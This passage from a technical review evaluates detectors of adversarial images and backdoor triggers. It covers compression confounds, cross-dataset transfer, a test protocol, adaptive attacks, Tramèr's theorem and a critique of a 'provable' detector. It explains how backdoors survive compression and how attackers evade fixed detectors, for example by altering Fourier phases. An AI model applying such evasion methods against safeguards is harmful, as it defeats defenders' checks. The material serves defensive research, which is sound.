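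*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which does not use the Fourier spectrum, includes a similar check. Its detector was 96.4% accurate on CIFAR images with Gaussian noise, and the precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%. This is good evidence that the detector responds to more than random noise. However, if 1 image in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 alarm in 300 would be correct.

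Compression can also cause missed detections by removing an attack's trace, but this harms the defender only if the attack still works. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* found in 2016 that JPEG could undo small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones. The difficult cases are attacks that still work after losing their finest detail, such as the low-frequency attacks on CLIP.

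Whether a hidden trigger in training data survives compression can depend heavily on how it alters the image. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images with the same neural-network codec before training a classifier on them. The FTrojan attack, which alters an image's spectrum to spread faint changes over the whole picture, then succeeded 12.5% of the time. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, succeeded 77.6% of the time.

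### When a detector learns the file format

Attack experiments often start with JPEG photographs. The researcher decodes each one, resizes it to the model's input size, adds the perturbation and saves the result in a lossless format such as PNG, because a second JPEG compression could damage the perturbation. If the clean half of the test set consists of the original files, the two halves also differ in format and in how many times they have been resized. A classifier can then separate them without detecting any perturbation, and a fixed spectral score may do the same.

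Researchers have documented this best for detectors of synthetic images. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that all six datasets they examined stored synthetic images as PNGs, while the real images were JPEGs or had mostly been JPEGs before. To test the effect of format alone, they gave a detector genuine face photographs that had never been compressed. It classified 80.5% as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, the figure rose to 94.8%, and at quality 60 to 100%. The photographs contained no generator traces, so compression cannot have raised the figure by destroying them.

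*AEROBLADE* (2024) reports an even simpler experiment on DIRE, a detector that uses the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. The experimenters took 1,000 of these difference images, all from synthetic pictures, and arbitrarily labelled half of them "real". Saving that half as JPEGs at quality 95 and the rest as PNGs was enough for DIRE to tell the groups apart.

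Attackers have also used compression as a backdoor trigger. Two earlier methods that Li and colleagues tested, ECA and CBA, teach a classifier to associate compression artefacts with the attacker's chosen class. Both depend on the clean training images being uncompressed. When Li and colleagues compressed the clean images as well as the poisoned ones, the attacks succeeded only 23% and 27% of the time on CIFAR-10.

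The file-format confound does not always inflate the main result. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested fixed scores for detecting synthetic images on real JPEGs and synthetic PNGs, then saved all the images as JPEG at quality 95 and tested again. The AUROCs on otherwise unprocessed images changed by at most 1 percentage point, but the apparent effect of further compression also changed. One score's AUROC had appeared to rise by 2.2 points under heavy JPEG compression, and matching the formats halved that gain. Almost all of the remaining gain came from one generator, BigGAN.

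Resizing mattered far more in their audit. One score detected BigGAN images with an AUROC of 91.1% when the software resized every image to 512 pixels on the short side, but only 52.8% at the original sizes. It detected Midjourney images better at their original sizes (98.9%) than after resizing (83.4%). DE-FIVE's score depends on image size, so it could be just as sensitive to resizing.

Controls for file history are possible but not yet routine. Besides Zhou and Wang, *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed real images. Grommelt and colleagues retrained their detectors on real and synthetic images with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes, and average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images lost about 7 percentage points on Wukong, which generates images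 of the same size, so some of their earlier accuracy on Wukong probably came from image size.

Zhong and colleagues do not say which file formats they used for DE-FIVE's clean and malicious images, and they report no tests with compression or resizing. Yang and colleagues also describe no control for format in the main FeatureLens experiments. A difference in format could therefore explain part of both results.

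### New image sources

A detector's most serious failures on new data may not show up in its recall. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability* trained its detector on one image collection and tested it on others, using universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that fool a model on many images. Three of the collections contain faces.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
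|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | the three face collections | 98.6–99.8% | 0.1–0.2% |
| MEDS (faces) | ImageNet | 95.0% | 35% |
| PubFig (faces) | ImageNet | 98.9% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE (faces) | ImageNet | 99.9% | 82% |

The detector trained on Multi-PIE flagged nearly every ImageNet image, including unaltered ones, so it caught nearly every attack but had an accuracy of 58.8%. Photographs of faces, especially studio portraits, have a narrower range of textures than ImageNet images, and the detector had probably learned to treat unfamiliar texture as a perturbation. Training on varied images and testing on a narrow collection worked much better.

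Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A detector in *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) needed a threshold of 5 on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 8.7 on ImageNet. Someone who used the CIFAR-10 threshold on ImageNet would be applying a setting chosen for a different range of scores for clean images.

### New attacks

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the spatial-frequency detector trained on FGSM caught nearly all BIM and PGD images but only 77% of FAB and Square images. FAB makes minimal changes to an image, and Square tries random square patches. False positives stayed near 0.1%. When the detector was trained on FAB instead, it caught every FGSM, BIM and PGD image. A defender who can train on only one attack should therefore pick one that leaves a weak trace. But MNIST is an easy setting, because almost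 any noise stands out against the digits' plain background.

FeatureLens's lowest accuracy on a new attack was 86.2%. Yang and colleagues got this result when they trained the small neural network version on Carlini-Wagner images and tested it on DAmageNet. The AUROC was still 99.2%, and under the normal model used above, a well-placed threshold would give an accuracy of about 96%. But the defender would need examples of the new attack to choose that threshold, and doesn't have them.

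Li and colleagues offer a stricter test, because their clean and poisoned images go through the same codec. Their own attack gives some regions of each poisoned image more bits than others, in a checkerboard pattern. Regions with more bits keep more fine detail, and this unevenness is the trigger. They also made FTrojan work again by having the codec preserve the parts of the image that carry its trigger, and they compressed clean images with the same kind of uneven allocation so that the allocation alone would not distinguish the poisoned ones.

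They then trained a linear classifier on the logarithms of the Fourier magnitudes, much like SpectralDefense's input detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean images that pass, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 checkerboard | 2 × 2 checkerboard | 86.9% |
| 8 × 8 checkerboard | 8 × 8 checkerboard | 71.0% |
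| Revived FTrojan | Revived FTrojan | 58.7% |
| 8 × 8 checkerboard | 2 × 2 checkerboard | 60.5% |
| 8 × 8 checkerboard | Revived FTrojan | 52.5% |

On both the 2 × 2 checkerboard and FTrojan, a detector trained on another pattern keeps a little under 30% of the matched detector's advantage over chance. On the checkerboard, the matched detector is 36.9 points above chance and the transferred one is 10.5 points above. On FTrojan, the figures are 8.7 and 2.5. The drop is smaller on FTrojan because even a detector trained on that attack was only slightly better than guessing.

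Part of the loss may come from a badly set threshold, which lowers balanced accuracy even if the detector ranks images well. Reporting AUROC as well would separate the effect of the threshold from that of poor ranking. Li and colleagues did not test transfer from the coarse pattern to the fine one, and they caution that one linear detector's failure does not show that better spectral detectors would fail. The results are also for backdoor triggers, which, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not computed from a trained model's gradients. Still, the attacks here use the same codec and have the same purpose, and changing the pattern was enough to remove most of the detector's value.

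Detectors may transfer poorly partly because they rely on the finest detail. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to recognise ProGAN faces, the networks did poorly on StyleGAN faces and on compressed, noisy or attacked ones. Removing high frequencies before training lowered accuracy on ProGAN but made two of the four networks more reliable on the other images. A separate network's accuracy on unfamiliar images rose for about six passes through the training data, then fell.

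### A test protocol for static attackers

A defender who wants to know whether a detector will work against attackers who ignore it could test it as follows:

1. Collect clean images from the place of use, including screenshots, edited photographs, synthetic pictures and files that have passed through messaging apps. Keep one part for setting the threshold and another for testing.
2. Decide what false-positive rate the service can afford, set the threshold on the first part and leave it there for every later test. For a target of 0.1%, each part needs at least 10,000 images, which gives about ten false alarms to count.
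3. Send clean and attacked images through the same decoding, resizing and saving steps. Add a control group with random noise of the same size as the perturbation.
4. Use several attacks and budgets, including DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner and budgets down to 1/255, and count only images that still fool the model after the service's normal processing.
5. If the detector learns from examples, or if its designers used attacks to choose settings, test it on attacks, target models and image sources that played no part in this.
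6. Report recall at the fixed false-positive rate separately for each attack and budget, and false positives separately for each kind of clean image. Treat altered versions of one photograph as a single case when calculating the margin of error.

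## Attackers who know the detector

A detector that passes the protocol above works against attackers who don't take it into account, but an attacker who knows the detector searches for an image that both fools the model and scores like a clean image.

### One score, 150,000 pixel values

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that an attacker can change. A fixed spectral score reduces them to one number. An attacker who keeps that number the same still has 150,527 degrees of freedom. A threshold restricts the attacker even less, because the score can move anywhere within the range of clean images, which vary widely.

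In the four-pixel image from earlier, with 9, 7 above 5, 3, exchanging the two columns changes every pixel by 2 but leaves all four Fourier magnitudes unchanged. A score computed only from magnitudes would therefore not change, even if it used all four. The Fourier transform of the full-sized colour image has about 75,000 magnitudes and about as many phases, so even if a detector fixed every magnitude, an attacker could still change the phases, which are about half of the numbers.

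A linear approximation shows how little such a constraint may cost. For small changes, there is one direction in which the model's error grows fastest and another in which the detector's score grows fastest. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Among perturbations of a given L2 size that leave the score unchanged, the most harmful one keeps this share of the unrestricted effect:

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

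The attacker keeps 87% of the effect when c = 0.5 and 31% when c = 0.95. If a detector used 51 numbers, as FeatureLens does, and their directions were unrelated to the attack, the attacker would lose less than 0.02% of the effect.

In practice the directions are related, because designers choose scores that respond to attacks. The number of free dimensions also doesn't prove that any are harmful. In principle, a model might err only when an image's high frequencies change, and a detector that measured those frequencies would then be enough.

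### Weakness in nearly every band

Real models, by contrast, were weak at all but the lowest frequencies in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 heat map, and the same was true on ImageNet. For the ImageNet test, they added single waves that changed a typical pixel value by about 18/255, with frequencies up to 31 cycles in each direction. Some of these waves cut accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Slightly stronger ones, at about 27/255, cut it to below 10%, and people could still recognise the pictures. Yin and colleagues did not need the model's gradients for this.

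A single wave of that strength would be easy to detect. At 31 cycles in the textured model image used earlier, it would have more than 1,000 times the power of neighbouring frequencies. So the experiment shows where models are weak, but not how a careful attacker would exploit that weakness.

Maiya and colleagues trained a separate network against computed perturbations at each of 64 frequencies, then attacked every network at each of the 64. The networks did well against attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of others, while training on low ones protected against fewer. So even retraining the model mostly protects against the frequencies used in training. A detector that checks one band does not change how the model responds to perturbations in the others.

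An attacker who moves the perturbation to another frequency band may need a larger budget, as low-frequency attacks on CLIP did. But a detector that measures only high-frequency energy will not pick up the extra energy if it lies outside that range.

### The record of adaptive tests

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that stronger attacks have since broken a number of other detectors.

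Most spectral detectors have not been tested against attackers who know the detector. Harder and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open question for SpectralDefense. Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE only against static attackers, and the FeatureLens results come from attacks that did not take the detector into account. The image-scaling detectors are an exception, since Quiring, Müller and Rieck attacked their own methods.

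*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison, although it is about forged faces instead of adversarial perturbations. The researchers suspected that detectors rely on how brightness in a face varies over time. They divided the face into patches, applied the Fourier transform to each patch's brightness over 16 frames, and changed the magnitudes while keeping the phases.

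They also built a defence, SpInShield. During its training, a second network looks for the magnitude changes that most disturb the detector, and the detector learns to give the same answer despite them. The table shows AUROCs averaged over six test sets. The four kinds of fixed distortion included removing random bands and adding noise to the magnitudes. The adaptive attackers had full access to the detector and optimised the changes for each video.

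| Detector | Unaltered videos | Fixed distortions | Adaptive changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeSTormer | 88.3% | 63.5% | 52.9% |
| SLF | 86.0% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| DFD-FCG | 91.7% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| SpInShield | 93.3% | 88.9% | 66.0% |

A plain video model without any special defence scored 46.7% under adaptive changes, slightly below chance.

SpInShield lost only about 4 points to the fixed distortions but 27 to the adaptive attackers, so its small loss to the fixed distortions did not prove that it no longer depended on the magnitudes. Under the normal model from the previous section, the 27-point loss corresponds to a fall in recall from about 42% to 4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its score of 66.0% against the adaptive attackers may also overstate its robustness, because they left the phases alone. Gu and colleagues assume that changing phases without spoiling the video is difficult.

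### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Breaking individual detectors doesn't show whether the next one can also be broken. Tramèr gave a more general reason to doubt detectors by proving that a robust one would also solve much of the problem of robust classification.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust on a picture at distance ε if it labels the unaltered picture correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2 on the same pictures:

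1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and output that image's label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered picture, its label must be "cat", because the picture is within ε of the original. If the detector rejects it, the search is certain to find an image that the detector accepts, since the original is such an image and lies within ε/2. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 from the altered picture and therefore at most ε from the original, so its label must also be "cat".

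The same thing happens on a number line. Suppose a detector labels everything within 1 of 0 "cat" and everything within 1 of 10 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at a distance of 8. An attacker moves the cat from 0 to 4, where the detector rejects it. Searching within 4 of that point covers everything from 0 to 8, where the detector accepts only cats. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

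Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within ε/2 to which the classifier gives a different label. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat, because the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

The constructed classifier would be far too slow to use. For CIFAR-10 and a detector robust at 8/255, it must search changes of up to four brightness steps in either direction, which gives nine options for each of 3,072 values, or about 10^2931 images. No known faster method is guaranteed to find the right one. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images,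 and the errors appear on new images. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled out a large gain in robustness from extra computation when the classifier runs.

### Near-perfect detection at 8/255

Most papers report error rates instead of the robust accuracy that the theorem uses. If q is the false-positive rate, m the share of attacks missed and e the classifier's error on clean images, then

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection}\;\geq\;1-(q+m+e)$$

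Suppose someone claims that a detector has 99% recall and 1% false positives on CIFAR-10 against every attack within 8/255, and the classifier it protects gets 95% of clean images right. Together, the detector and classifier then have a robust accuracy of at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05) = 93%. By the theorem, there is also a classifier that has 93% robust accuracy at 4/255 without a detector. The best figure Tramèr cited was about 79%, for adversarial training without extra data. That figure dates from 2021, so today's best may be higher, but anyone claiming 93% would still need to explain where the improvement came from.

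The random forest that Lorenz and colleagues trained on image spectra comes close to such a claim. It detected every AutoAttack image at 8/255 and wrongly flagged about 8% of clean ones. With the same 5% classification error, that gives 87%. The theorem doesn't contradict this measurement, which covered only one attack, but it makes it doubtful that the detector would do as well against every attack with the same budget.

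Tramèr made this calculation for 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any then known. For example, feature squeezing's results on ImageNet implied 67% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, while the best classifier reached 54%. The Mahalanobis detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 81% at 10/255, while the best classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

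Adaptive tests can be too weak as well. In its designers' tests, one detector reportedly caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, with at most 20% false positives, at an L2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should flag.

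Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. People usually measure an adversarial patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. This measure does not obey the inequality, so the theorem does not apply to patches measured this way. It also does not apply to written instructions with no limit on the size of the change.

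Tramèr states the theorem for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Applying it to a VLM would first require defining which free-text answers count as correct. DE-FIVE's published results also cannot go into the formula, because an AUROC alone does not determine the two error rates.

The theorem's most important limit is that an image counts as a failure if a harmful alteration exists, whether or not an attacker could find it, so a detector can fail this standard and still stop many real attacks.

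### Secrecy, randomness and cost

An attacker can easily guess roughly where a secret threshold lies, because a service that wrongly flags 1% of clean images must set it above 99% of their scores. An image that scores near the middle of the clean range passes any such threshold. Hiding the whole method protects better until someone leaks or reconstructs it. Secrecy helps most against an attacker with a single attempt, like the job applicant with the doctored résumé photo, and least against a jailbreaker who can learn from each refusal.

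A detector can be made less predictable by randomising it, for example by choosing new frequency bands for each image. An attacker then needs an image that passes most of the possible choices. Tramèr notes that the theorem extends to randomised detectors. One way to show this is to construct a second detector that outputs a label only if more than half of the random choices would output it, and otherwise rejects the image. If the second detector fails on an image, the randomised one must fail on it at least half the time, so the majority vote at most doubles the error rate. The second detector is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it. Randomisation can increase the computation an attacker needs, but stopping every attack would still require a breakthrough in classification.

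Combining detectors adds constraints, but ten scores still leave more than 150,000 pixel values free. The defense therefore depends on whether the scores jointly restrict the changes that the attack needs. Even complementary detectors, such as feature squeezing and input spectra, may both miss perturbations of a certain size.

Making evasion harder is a more modest and better supported aim. Hiding the peaks of a whole-picture scaling attack damaged the hidden picture, although hiding those of a small trigger barely reduced its success. SpInShield remained 6.5 points ahead of the next-best detector under adaptive changes. To show that evasion has become harder, a researcher should compare the attack's success with and without evasion at the same budget, and report the loss of image quality and the extra computation. Without that comparison, DE-FIVE's score doesn't show whether the burden on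 an attacker is heavy or negligible.

A detector may be worth running just to catch careless attackers, who reuse a standard attack without checking for defences. Recall against static attackers is then the right measure. The detector's value depends on how many attackers are careless, which laboratory tests can't measure, and on whether they choose a small perturbation budget.

### What "provable" detection guarantees

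*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often impractical because they require too much computation. It describes empirical defences, including detectors, as computationally practical but without guarantees. *Provable Adversarial Detection* aims to give a detector such a guarantee.

The method compares two representations of an image. The first is the network's internal features. To make the second, the detector converts each pixel value to a whole number on a fine scale and rounds it to one of the two neighbouring primes, chosen by a secret bit for that value. On a scale of 100, for example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. The detector then finds the nearest reference images in each representation and measures how differently the two groups are arranged. A trained classifier uses six such measurements to decide whether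 the image is adversarial.

The main theorem states that, with high probability, this discrepancy differs between a clean image and its attacked version by at least

$$\tau=\max\{L_{\text{adv}}-U_{\text{clean}},\;L_{\text{clean}}-U_{\text{adv}},\;0\}$$

L and U are lower and upper limits on the discrepancy. If the limits for clean and attacked images overlap, τ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee. The guarantee therefore depends on whether τ is positive for real images.

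For an attacked image, the lower limit is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=2\theta(1-\theta)\,(\gamma-D)_+^2$$

Here γ is the gap between the nearer and farther neighbours in the network's features, θ is the share of neighbours in the farther group, and D is the greatest distance between neighbours in the prime-rounded version. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, so γ has to exceed D for the difference to count. In the paper's illustration, γ is 3.567. The paper's upper limit for D is at least twice the distance to the farthest reference image. For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is below 3.567 only if every reference image differs from it by no more than about 8/255 in a typical pixel value, and the photographs in a varied collection differ by more than that. The true D may be smaller than the limit, but the proof does not show that it is.

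The paper also claims that τ grows with the square of the attacker's budget, but the printed derivation doesn't support this. Its lower bound on γ is the gap for the clean image minus a term proportional to ε, so the bound shrinks as the budget grows. The derivation assumes an upper bound on how far a perturbation moves the network's features on average. To show that larger attacks are easier to detect, it would need a lower bound that holds for the perturbation the attacker picks.

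Another assumption is that an attack does not change which reference images are nearest. This is reasonable for the rounded pixels, which barely change. For the network's features, it conflicts with the paper's explanation of the method, in which an attacked image jumps towards the wrong class and gets different neighbours.

The secret bits also change the image very little. On a scale of 10,000, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so a bit changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one ordinary brightness step. Accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% as the scale rose from 1,000 to 100 million, and at 100 million the choice of prime has almost no effect on the pixel value. An attacker who ignored the bits and worked with the plain pixels would probably lose little.

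The detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of 13 static attacks and 85.7% accurate on the other, which blurs the image. The paper lists smooth, low-frequency changes as a limitation. Against adaptive attackers who knew everything except the bits, accuracy was between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images. These attackers tried to keep the features close to those of the clean original. The detector never sees that original, so an image can pass without meeting this condition, and a less restricted attacker might do better.

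The adaptive results are compatible with what is known about robust classification. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, an accuracy of 84% to 90% means that the detector's two error rates add up to between 20% and 32%. With a 5% classification error, this implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 63% to 75%. If the attack budget was 8/255, that accuracy would apply at 4/255, where 79% has already been achieved. The static result for PGD, 97.8%, would imply about 91% if it held for every attack.
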